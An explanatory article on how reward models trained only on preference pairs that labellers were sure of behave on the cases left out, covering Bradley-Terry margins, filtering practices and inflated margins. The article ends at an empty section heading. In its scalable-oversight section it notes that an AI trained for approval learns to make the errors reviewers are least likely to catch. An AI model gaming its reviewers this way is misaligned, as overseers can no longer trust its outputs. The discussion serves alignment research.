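# Reward models trained only where humans feel sure, and how they behave elsewhere

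## Reward models and the cases their training data leave out

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train a model or select outputs. It replaces explicit rules, because people find it hard to define a helpful answer precisely enough for a computer but can usually pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant, developers collect these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce answers that score well.

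Developers often remove cases in which labellers were unsure, saw a tie, had only a weak preference or disagreed with one another, and sometimes they never collect such cases. The result is confident-only data. A reward model trained on this data still scores any text it receives, but its scores for kinds of text missing from the data are extrapolations. Its coverage gap is the set of cases on which developers will use it but for which it has little or no training data. How much to trust scores in this gap depends on how training turns labellers' choices into scores and why the labellers were unsure.

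### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. To build the reward model, a developer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into one number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which documents a family of reasoning models from NVIDIA, gives a typical recipe. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass through their human preference pairs. Training for longer gave worse results.

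What ties the number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the difference between them is the margin. A margin of zero predicts an even split between labellers. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

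loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The margin is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the margin a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the margin nearly three times as strongly. If 73 of 100 labellers pick A, these adjustments cancel at a margin of almost exactly 1, because the best-fitting margin for a single pair is the logarithm of the ratio of votes, here log(73/27).

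*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. A poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 2.

In practice, though, nobody collects 100 votes per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that uses the same formula. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot was compared over 26,000 times on average. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared only once, with one other response. That is far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for every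 response, and the method works only because the network predicts scores from features that responses share. So even in ordinary cases, a response's score is a prediction based on its resemblance to other text, which is why the contents of the training data matter so much.

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. They can generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest, which is known as best-of-N selection. Or they can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which updates the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

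Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order. That holds for best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning the size of the reward differences also matters, because the usual objective balances reward against a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. Zhao shows that the optimal model under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A margin, or difference in reward, between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(margin/β). With β at 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a margin of 3 by about 400. A reward model that gave two equally good responses a margin of 3 would nearly eliminate one of them.

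### Four meanings of "sure"

A developer who wants to keep only the labels people were sure of must choose among at least four measures. Stated confidence is the labeller's own estimate of the chance that the verdict is right. Strength of preference is how much better the labeller finds the chosen response. Agreement is the share of labellers who reach the same verdict. Correctness is whether the verdict matches the true answer, where there is one.

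A labeller can be confident in a judgement without having a strong preference or being right. A proofreader can be certain that one letter is better because it has one fewer misplaced comma, yet hardly care about the difference. Five people with no legal training can all strongly and confidently prefer the more fluent of two answers about contract law, and all be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

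Preference datasets tend to record how strongly people prefer one response over another and whether they agree. In MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, four people judge each pair and mark their preference as clear or slight. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such signals can replace one another. Their method ranks preference pairs by a signal of preference strength and trains the reward model to give larger margins to higher-ranked pairs. They tried three signals on MultiPref and scored the results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most tasks require the reward model to pick the correct response out of four. Agreement between labellers raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Stated strength raised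 it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time, which is short for strong preferences in simpler choice experiments, did not help.

Stated strength may still be useful. It had only two levels, so many pairs could not be ranked against each other, and MultiPref's labellers also had to write justifications, which probably made the timings less reliable. The experiment does show that filtering on agreement is different from filtering on stated strength. None of the three signs measures whether the labeller was right.

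### Three reasons for being unsure

A good reward model should give a small margin to a near tie, a pair whose two responses are about equally good. For example, if a prompt asks for a prime number below ten, the responses 3 and 7 are a near tie. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests this on prompts with several valid answers. Every valid answer has to outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong has to exceed the spread among the valid answers. Valid answers at 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 with a wrong one at 0.5 would pass. If the last valid answer scored 4.5 instead, the order would still be correct, but the reward model would fail because its scores for the valid answers would be too far apart.

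In a divided pair, by contrast, labellers hold clear but opposite preferences, and each may feel sure. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreements in MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Another asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response objects to the idea, and the other lists ways to do it.

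Labellers disagreed about which response was better, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The shares fall to 11% and 15% if we count only pairs where one labeller clearly preferred one response and another clearly preferred the other. According to Zhang and colleagues, factors such as taste and vague prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

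The Bradley-Terry formula fits these pairs badly. Sun and colleagues show that one can derive it by assuming that each response has one true value, which each labeller perceives with some personal bias, so that disagreement is error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another view, in which each labeller has their own reward function and training merges these into one. The second view seems clearly closer to the facts for the necklace question.

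Zhang and colleagues want a reward model to treat a pair that divides labellers as a tie, or at least to give the favoured response a smaller advantage than it would get if labellers agreed. A small margin is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement. Ten people who don't care and pick at random produce a margin near zero, and so do ten people who split five against five over something they care about. To tell these cases apart, the reward model has to predict disagreement separately, for instance as a spread of scores for each response.

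In the remaining kind of case, the beyond-competence case, there is a right answer but the labeller cannot determine it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people judging code when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes several ways this can happen. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Designing the best transit system for a city may take more computation than a person can do. Bias can also lead people to wrong answers on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

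A small margin would be a failure here. If one program runs and the other crashes, the reward model should score the working one higher, by a wide margin if possible, even if the labellers were evenly split. So when labellers are unsure, the right margin can be small or wide, depending on why they are unsure.

It is often impossible to tell from the labels why labellers disagreed. When Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements by hand, errors in the responses played a part in 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and they note that labellers can find errors hard to detect. Some split votes that look like differences in taste presumably arose because one labeller caught a mistake that the others missed. When a case is beyond the labellers' competence, they may show no doubt at all if the wrong answer is persuasive enough.

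### Bad labels or no labels

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI outputs that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system it oversees.

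The cases that people aren't competent to judge matter most for supervision, because the reward model's score may be the only supervision available. In cases people can judge, the model mostly saves labour, and someone can look into any score that seems odd.

Confident-only data probably contain the fewest examples of cases beyond the labellers' competence. A labeller who cannot tell whether a program runs may say so, call a tie, or guess, and guesses produce split votes. Any of these can get the pair removed, depending on the laboratory's filtering rules. The cases that remain are the ones where everybody felt sure, including those where a wrong answer looked convincing. This is an inference from how such filters work, not a measured result, and the size of the effect will vary between datasets.

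One option is to keep the hard cases and train on whatever labels people give. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If labellers pick the right response 70% of the time, the best-fitting margin is log(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of the right response. That is smaller than it should be, but it ranks the responses correctly. If a persuasive falsehood leads 70% of labellers to pick the wrong response, the margin is 0.85 in the wrong direction, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of that wrong margin. Irving and Askell observe that majority voting has the same weakness. The majority of three independent labellers is right about 78% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only about 22% of the time if each is right 30% of the time.

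Optimisation makes systematic mistakes more harmful. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but its argument also applies here. A system trained for approval on such tasks will make the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, because the errors they do catch reduce its reward.

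The alternative is to leave the hard cases out, train on reliable labels and hope that the reward model generalises. Sun and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this hope. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural-network reward model's predicted preferences approach the true ones as data accumulate. But such a guarantee applies to pairs like those in the training data, and the hard pairs have been left out.

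In Zhao's example, a labeller compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the more cautious one, which admits uncertainty, to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label isn't enough to tell how much the labeller valued caution and how much brevity. One reward model might learn to favour caution and another to favour length, and both would fit this pair perfectly. But they would disagree when comparing a long, wrong answer with a short one that has the right caveats, and the confident labels may not be enough to tell which model is right.

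*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. It proves that no training strategy that treats all robustly capable agents alike is certain to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem is about agents that answer questions, not reward models, and it doesn't show that failure is likely. Still, it means that correct labels on the cases people can judge don't by themselves guarantee good behavior on the rest.

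Bowkis and colleagues say developers can rely on generalisation from easier tasks or improve the training signal on the hard ones, for example by giving judges better help. Checking whether a reward model has generalised to cases beyond human competence requires knowing the right answers, and developers left those cases out because they lacked the answers. As a partial way around this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting on tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot. The layperson supplies the labels, and the expert checks them.

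## What happens to the cases labellers are unsure about

Cases that labellers are unsure about can drop out of preference data at several points. Some prompts never reach a labeller. Labellers skip others or press a button that removes the pair. Developers then apply rules about weak preferences and disputed pairs, and some use a model's confidence to decide which remaining pairs to trust.

### Choosing the prompts

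Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They recommended tasks that are "as intuitive and familiar as possible". At Anthropic, they paid crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers also chose the topics, and presumably picked ones they could follow.

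Other developers exclude topics outright. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's public dataset of 40,476 preference pairs. They told labellers to flag certain tasks and leave them unrated, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, prompts that need a response of more than 2,000 words, and questions that need knowledge of events after July 2024. Most labellers also had to skip tasks that involved real programming, but a separate group with software engineering experience rated coding prompts.

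### Skips, ties and weak preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave labellers two ways to register uncertainty. The labellers compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They could choose a clip, click "tie" or click "can't tell". A tie stayed in the data as an even split, which trains the reward model towards a margin of zero. A "can't tell" removed the pair. The instructions for one task, keeping a pendulum upright, warned labellers to expect many "can't tells" when the pendulum was off the side of the screen, so the removed pairs were concentrated in that situation.

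Separate buttons for near ties and for cases beyond the labeller's competence are useful, because the two call for different margins. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) combines them in the lowest point on its rating scale, "negligibly better / unsure", so anyone who later drops that category can't tell which kind of case they are losing.

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to record how strongly they preferred a reply. They discarded ties and comparisons marked with the weakest preference, then gave the rest equal weight. They did not filter on agreement, and their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They also did not filter for correctness. They did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

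*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its reward model on all its preference data "after filtering out samples with similar responses". Results in *Llama 2* suggest why. Its reward models were most accurate on pairs where labellers had rated one response "significantly better", and accuracy fell as the responses became more alike. Labellers also agreed with one another less when the responses were similar. Llama 2's developers argued that accuracy on pairs with distinct responses matters most for improving the chatbot.

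### Disputed pairs

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team left out zero, which would have meant a tie, because it wanted labellers to look harder at small differences. Labellers could still skip a pair or declare both responses invalid, which left under 10% of pairs with fewer than three usable ratings.

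For each pair, the team kept the three ratings closest to one another. It dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. It then averaged the three ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped every pair that came out at zero, which removed 22% of the rest. Together the two rules removed about 30% of the pairs, leaving 7,118.

The rounding rule removed pairs on which labellers had slight, split preferences, many of them presumably near ties, and the two-point limit removed stronger disagreements. Labellers could not answer zero, so a pair's average could round to zero only if they picked different winners. The two-point limit meant that their preferences also had to be slight, such as −1, −1 and 1. In every remaining pair, the ratings that counted all favour the same response.

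Some pairs that labellers disagreed on still enter the training data as if they had agreed. If five people rate a pair 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2, the three closest ratings are identical, so the three-to-two split is recorded as a unanimous preference.

These rules also make the data look more reliable. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.878 after all the filtering. A high published kappa may therefore reflect strict filtering as much as careful labelling. The 352 validation pairs went through the same filter, so testing on them cannot show how the reward model handles the pairs that were filtered out.

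*HelpSteer3-Preference* uses nearly the same rules. It includes the pairs whose ratings average zero but leaves them out of reward-model training. Ratings in its multilingual part cluster around zero, while those for English general, science and coding prompts cluster around −2 and 2, so dropping the zeros must remove a larger share of the multilingual pairs than of the others. The difference may be partly because a different company supplied the multilingual labellers, who hedged more often. If so, how much data remains for each language would depend partly on the habits of one company's labellers.

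### Filtering with a model

Developers can also use a reward model to choose which pairs to keep. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response outscored the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from pairs with well-written prompts, useful types of task and labels that matched the reward model's scores. It was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

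It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the reward model's part in the selection. A filter like this also removes good labels whenever the reward model is wrong, which is most likely on unfamiliar topics.

For most commercial models, outsiders can't check what happens to the cases labellers are unsure about. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that they mostly lack details of how developers selected prompts and filtered data.

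### Tasks with checkable answers

Some developers avoid unsure labellers by training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and competitive programming. According to Chalkidis, Mistral aligned its model Magistral only on problems with verifiable solutions.

Training on checkable tasks also selects cases, but by whether an answer can be verified rather than by whether labellers feel sure. It includes an olympiad problem with a known numerical answer, even though most labellers couldn't judge a solution to it, and excludes a comparison of two short stories, even if every reader would prefer the same one. Checkable tasks can therefore restore some of the cases that confident-only data leave out because they are beyond labellers' competence. Both approaches miss cases with neither an answer key nor a confident judge, such as whether a ten-year research plan is sound.

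Human preferences and automatic checks also do not necessarily reward the same thing on the same task. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on the coding part of HelpSteer3-Preference, then tested it on the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The model picked the correct program in 54.8% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect this is because their labellers also had to consider comments and coding style, while JudgeBench answers are judged only on correctness.

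### The case for filtering

Developers filter out unsure labels because they expect more of them to be wrong, and training on wrong labels makes a model worse. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much worse on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversation. They trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then made a known share of the labels wrong, trained a smaller language model directly on the labelled pairs, and measured its win rate, which is how often its output beat that of the same model before this training. With under 30% of labels wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

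Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error:

- Labels flip at random, whatever the responses are like.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so close pairs flip most often. With a true margin of 0.2, about 45% of labels are wrong, and with a margin of 3, about 5% are.
- Random errors are added to the true scores before the comparison, which again mostly flips close pairs.

The filter kept a pair only if its true margin implied a high enough probability that the better response would win. A threshold of 0.8 (a margin of about 1.4) removed over half the data but still consistently improved results when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. A threshold of 0.99 made results worse for every kind of error because too little data remained.

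This is good evidence that deleting half of a dataset can help. But the filter used the same scores that defined the truth, an advantage no real developer has. The experiment also had no systematic labelling errors, such as believing persuasive falsehoods, which a filter based on labellers' confidence would keep.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, had no ground-truth labels. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, from which Bai and colleagues had already excluded the weakest preferences. In about a quarter of the pairs, the response that the labeller had rejected scored higher on average across the ten models. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeller chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice.

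The team then sorted the pairs by average margin into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The two lowest groups harmed accuracy, and the next two gave roughly chance results. The other groups all helped, though the highest did not do best on its own. So training on around 40% of this dataset with its original labels seems to have had little or no benefit. To address this, the team corrected or softened doubtful labels, which keeps the prompts in the data.

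There is a mathematical argument too, from *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025). It concerns regret, the true reward lost by picking the response that the learned model scores highest instead of the best one. If the learned rewards have a mean squared error of ε, regret is at most a constant times ε^(1/3) without further assumptions. If the best response usually wins clearly, the exponent becomes 1/(3 − 2α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when preferences are clearer. With ε at 0.001, and ignoring the constants, the bound falls from 0.1 towards 0.001 as α approaches 1. It falls because a small scoring error can't change the choice when the best response is far ahead.

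In simulations, Luo and colleagues made between 10% and 80% of the training pairs ambiguous by redrawing the probability that a given response wins from between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test cases rose with the share of ambiguous pairs, and the researchers suggest that developers may need to filter such pairs out. But the ambiguous labels replaced clear ones, so the experiment shows that clear labels are more useful than ambiguous ones. It did not test whether removing the ambiguous ones would have helped.

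The theorem doesn't settle that either. Its guarantee depends on how clear preferences are across the prompts on which the model will be judged, and deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't make preferences on users' prompts clearer. Luo and colleagues also have to assume coverage, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the data rarely include comparisons with some possible responses.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, found that responses of similar quality can be the most useful for training. They scored the quality of several responses to each prompt, put the third of prompts with the widest spread of scores in one group, and divided the rest by average score. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each group separately and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction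 following. Training on prompts whose responses had high, similar scores gave a win rate of 25.2%, against 17.5% for the full dataset and 4.2% for the prompts with the widest spread.

The differences were much smaller on a dataset with human labels, and the winning group's responses were better as well as more similar. Even so, the result is evidence against routinely discarding similar responses. The case for filtering is about unreliable labels, and two similar responses can still have a reliable label.

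Filtering out the pairs labellers are unsure about seems justified when labels are plentiful, mistakes are concentrated in pairs of similar quality, and the discarded pairs are spread fairly evenly across topics. An average benchmark score can't show how evenly they are spread, so developers need to record how many pairs they discard from each topic.

### Recording the losses

A usable record needs little more than a log entry for each pair:

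1. Take a sample of the requests that users actually send, or are likely to send, and sort it by topic and difficulty. Start here, because a topic that the prompt rules exclude will never show up as a loss later. Judge difficulty independently of the labellers' doubts, for instance with expert ratings or, as Djuhera and colleagues did, with a language model.
2. For every pair that leaves the data, log the reason: excluded prompt, skip, tie, "can't tell", weak preference, dispute or model filter. Keep the individual ratings, since averages hide three-to-two splits.
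3. Work out the rate of each kind of loss for each topic and level of difficulty.
4. Divide each topic's share of the final training data by its share of use. A ratio far below 1 points to a coverage gap.
5. Set aside a random sample of the dropped pairs for testing.

Here is an invented example. A developer collects 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are about combining medications, and loses 20% of them.

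| | Medication | Everything else | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Skipped | 350 | 180 | 530 |
| "Can't tell" | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Tie | 30 | 380 | 410 |
| Weak preference | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Disputed | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Kept | 300 | 7,700 | 8,000 |
| Share lost | 70% | 14% | 20% |

Filtering cuts medication from 10% of the pairs to under 4%, so reporting only the 20% figure would understate its effect. If 15% of users' questions are about medication, the topic has a quarter of the weight in training that it has in use (a ratio of 0.25).

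Skips and "can't tells" account for 420 of the 700 lost medication pairs, which suggests that the labellers lacked the knowledge to judge them. Outside medication, most of the lost pairs are ties and weak preferences, which are probably less worrying. Someone should read a sample of the 200 disputed medication pairs, because the counts can't show whether those labellers differed in taste or some missed an error.

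The shortage is worse among hard cases. Suppose 600 of the medication pairs were hard, involving several drugs and an existing illness, and only 30 of those were kept. The developer then has 270 easy examples and 30 hard ones. Collecting another 1,000 medication pairs from the same labellers would add only about 30 more hard ones, so hiring pharmacists would make more sense.

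## How selecting confident cases changes the reward that is learned

Removing pairs changes the reward that the model learns, as well as leaving less data. Selecting pairs by how annotators voted leaves labels that overstate how strongly people prefer one response to the other. If whole kinds of pairs are missing, the remaining data may not determine how much each quality of a response should count.

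### Unanimous votes inflate the margins

Suppose n labellers judge a pair independently, and each picks response A with probability p. All n pick A with probability p^n, and all pick B with probability (1 − p)^n. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the chance that a surviving label favours A is

p^n / (p^n + (1 − p)^n) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^n)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, (1 − p)/p equals e^(−m), where m is the true margin. Substituting gives

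P(label favours A, given that all n agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−nm)) = sigmoid(n × m)

A reward model that fits these labels well therefore learns n times the true margin. With three labellers, the numbers are as follows.

| True preference for A | True margin | Pairs that survive | Preference among survivors | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
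| 70% | 0.85 | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 73% | 99.9% | 6.59 |

Selecting confident cases can change the learned reward even when no labeller makes a mistake. When 60% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen labellers all choose A 21.6% of the time and all choose B 6.4% of the time. A filter that keeps only unanimous cases discards the other 72%, which held the evidence that people were divided.

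Looser selection rules inflate the margin less. If a pair's votes split k to n − k, the probability that A has more votes is sigmoid(d × m), where d is the lead in votes and m is the true margin. Training on four-to-one splits therefore triples the margin, while training on three-to-two splits leaves it unchanged. Taking the majority of three votes without dropping any pairs still turns a 60% preference into 65%, which is about 1.5 times the true margin. Training on every individual vote avoids this inflation.

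Discarding one labeller's weak preferences changes the learned reward less than requiring several labellers to agree. Sun and colleagues assume that a labeller's bias in comparing two responses follows a logistic distribution, and that the labeller reports a clear preference only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold t. If m is A's true reward margin over B, the chance of a clear preference is sigmoid(m − t) for A and sigmoid(−m − t) for B. When the true preference for A is 60% and t = 1, 55% of pairs are kept and A wins 64% of them. However high the threshold, A's share stays below sigmoid(2m), or 69% in this example. Under this model, Anthropic's practice of dropping the weakest preferences could at most double the learned margins.

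The factor of n also depends on labellers voting independently. Labellers who share guidelines, training or misconceptions will agree more often than the formula predicts. If all three copied one person's vote on 30% of pairs, a 60% preference would look like 67% after filtering, and the margin would grow by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3. If they always voted alike, the filter would remove no pairs and the margin would not grow.

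If every reward margin grows by the same factor, the order of the responses stays the same, so best-of-N selection picks the same answers. In reinforcement learning, however, tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing the drift penalty β by three. With β at 0.5, a true 60% preference should multiply the odds between two responses by 2.25, but the tripled margin multiplies them by 11.4. A developer who tunes β by looking at the outputs might cancel a uniform inflation without noticing it.

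Uneven inflation is harder to cancel. It can arise when some topics have more labellers per pair than others, or when labellers on some topics think more alike. It can also change which response ranks higher if the reward model can't tell two kinds of pair apart. Suppose every pair has a longer and a shorter response. In 85% of pairs, 60% of labellers prefer the longer one. In the other 15%, the longer response contains an error that every labeller spots but the reward model can't detect, so all the votes go to the shorter one. Overall, the longer response gets 51% of the votes. But if only pairs with three unanimous votes are kept, it wins just 47% of them, so the reward model learns to prefer the shorter response.

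Filtering on votes also makes it hard to judge how clear people's preferences are, and the stronger guarantee from Luo and colleagues requires them to be clear. Keeping only pairs where all three votes agree makes a 55% preference look like 65%, so anyone who checked this condition on the filtered labels would overestimate how clear preferences are. Developers can directly measure whether real reward models are overconfident on divided pairs, and a later section covers the results.

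### Selecting on the pair itself

A rule based only on the prompt and the responses has no such effect on the labels. If a developer removes every legal question, or every pair with two similar responses, a 60% preference in any remaining pair stays at 60%. NVIDIA's exclusion of medical and legal prompts and Meta's removal of similar responses are both rules of this kind. Skips are harder to classify. Skipping a pair because the topic is unfamiliar is a reaction to the pair itself, but skipping it after failing to pick a winner is closer to filtering on votes.

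With enough data, this kind of selection does no harm if the reward model can represent the true reward and the remaining pairs determine the model's parameters.

The condition on representation can easily fail. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the developer keeps only pairs in which both answers are under 300 words. A reward model that can represent only a straight-line effect of length will fit these pairs well but give its highest scores to 2,000-word answers. A more flexible model could represent the change in preference at 300 words, but it would have no data on where that change occurs.

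When both conditions hold, extrapolation can work very well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numbers, with a true reward equal to a weighted sum of those numbers. They generated 10,000 preference labels on pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. They then compared fitting a reward model and optimising against it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, even though no label involved it. The 50 labelled responses varied enough to determine all 16 weights.

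Song and colleagues then removed the shared features by simulating 500 unrelated responses. They labelled pairs from half of them and ran DPO again. The average probability of the unlabelled responses went up, even though the data contained no information about their quality. So a reward model relies on the structure that labelled and unlabelled cases share to extrapolate, and the labels have to cover that structure.

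### Weights that confident pairs leave undetermined

Consider a reward model that scores only two qualities, fluency and accuracy, and adds them up with a weight on each:

reward = (fluency weight × fluency) + (accuracy weight × accuracy)

This setup is simpler than a real reward model, but not unrealistically so. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that developers often freeze the language model and train only the small layer added on top. The reward is then a weighted sum of the frozen model's features, and the fit depends only on the differences between the two responses' features.

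Suppose that in every pair the developer kept, the better response is one unit more fluent and one unit more accurate. Weights of (1, 1) give it a margin of 1 + 1 = 2, and weights of (0, 2), which ignore fluency, give it 0 + 2 = 2. Both predict that 88% of labellers will prefer the better response, so they have the same loss on every pair.

The two sets of weights disagree about a hard pair in which one response is two units more fluent but one unit less accurate:

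- With weights (1, 1), its margin is 2 − 1 = +1, and the model predicts that 73% will prefer it.
- With weights (0, 2), its margin is 0 − 2 = −2, and the model predicts that 12% will prefer it.

A million more pairs like those in the training data would not help, because each constrains only the sum of the weights. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit equally well.

A few dozen votes on a different kind of pair would usually be enough to tell the two sets of weights apart. If two responses are equally accurate and one is a unit more fluent, weights (1, 1) predict a 73% preference for the more fluent one, while weights (0, 2) predict an even split. Labellers don't need special expertise if the facts in both responses are easy to check. Asking them about the hard pair itself is riskier, because people who can't see the inaccuracy will vote for the more fluent response whatever they value.

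Confidence filters tend to remove the informative pairs. Suppose the true reward gives fluency and accuracy a weight of 1 each. If one response is a unit better on both, the margin is 2 and three labellers all agree 69% of the time. If one response is a unit more fluent and the other a unit more accurate, the margin is 0 and all three agree only 25% of the time. So even if fluency and accuracy were unrelated in the original data, they would tend to go together after filtering. The filter also tends to remove close pairs, where each vote carries more information about the margin. In the Bradley-Terry model, that information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. It is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.105, less than half as much, for a pair that splits 88 to 12.

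Inflated margins make the ambiguity worse. If the developer keeps only pairs on which three independent labellers agreed, the learned weights have to add up to 6 instead of 2. Weights of (3, 3) and (0, 6) both fit, but they give the hard pair margins of +3 and −6, or predicted preferences of 95% and 0.2%. The reward model's prediction for that pair is now close to certain, although it is no more likely to be right than before.

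In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights are bounded. They prove that, with high probability, the typical error in the model's margins on the training pairs then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. The result doesn't limit changes to the weights that leave every training margin unchanged. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 2) is one such change, so the margin on the hard pair can be off by 3 even when the error on the training pairs is zero.

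Real datasets are rarely so extreme, and usually include a few unusual pairs. Suppose that in 1% of the kept pairs, one response is more fluent and the other is more accurate, while in the other 99%, one response is better on both. The data now determine both weights, but the bound on the error in their difference is about ten times looser than the bound for their sum. To make it equally tight, the developer would need roughly 100 times as many pairs, or a modest number of pairs chosen because the two qualities conflict.

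In practice nobody knows the full list of qualities. Zhao describes a model that can rely on either a core feature or a shortcut whose link with the right answer is strong in some settings and weak in others. If the link is equally strong in all the training data, the data don't show that the shortcut is unreliable. Data from several sources help only if the link varies between them. A developer who collects preferences from three companies but applies the same confidence filter to all the data may lose much of that variation.

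### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

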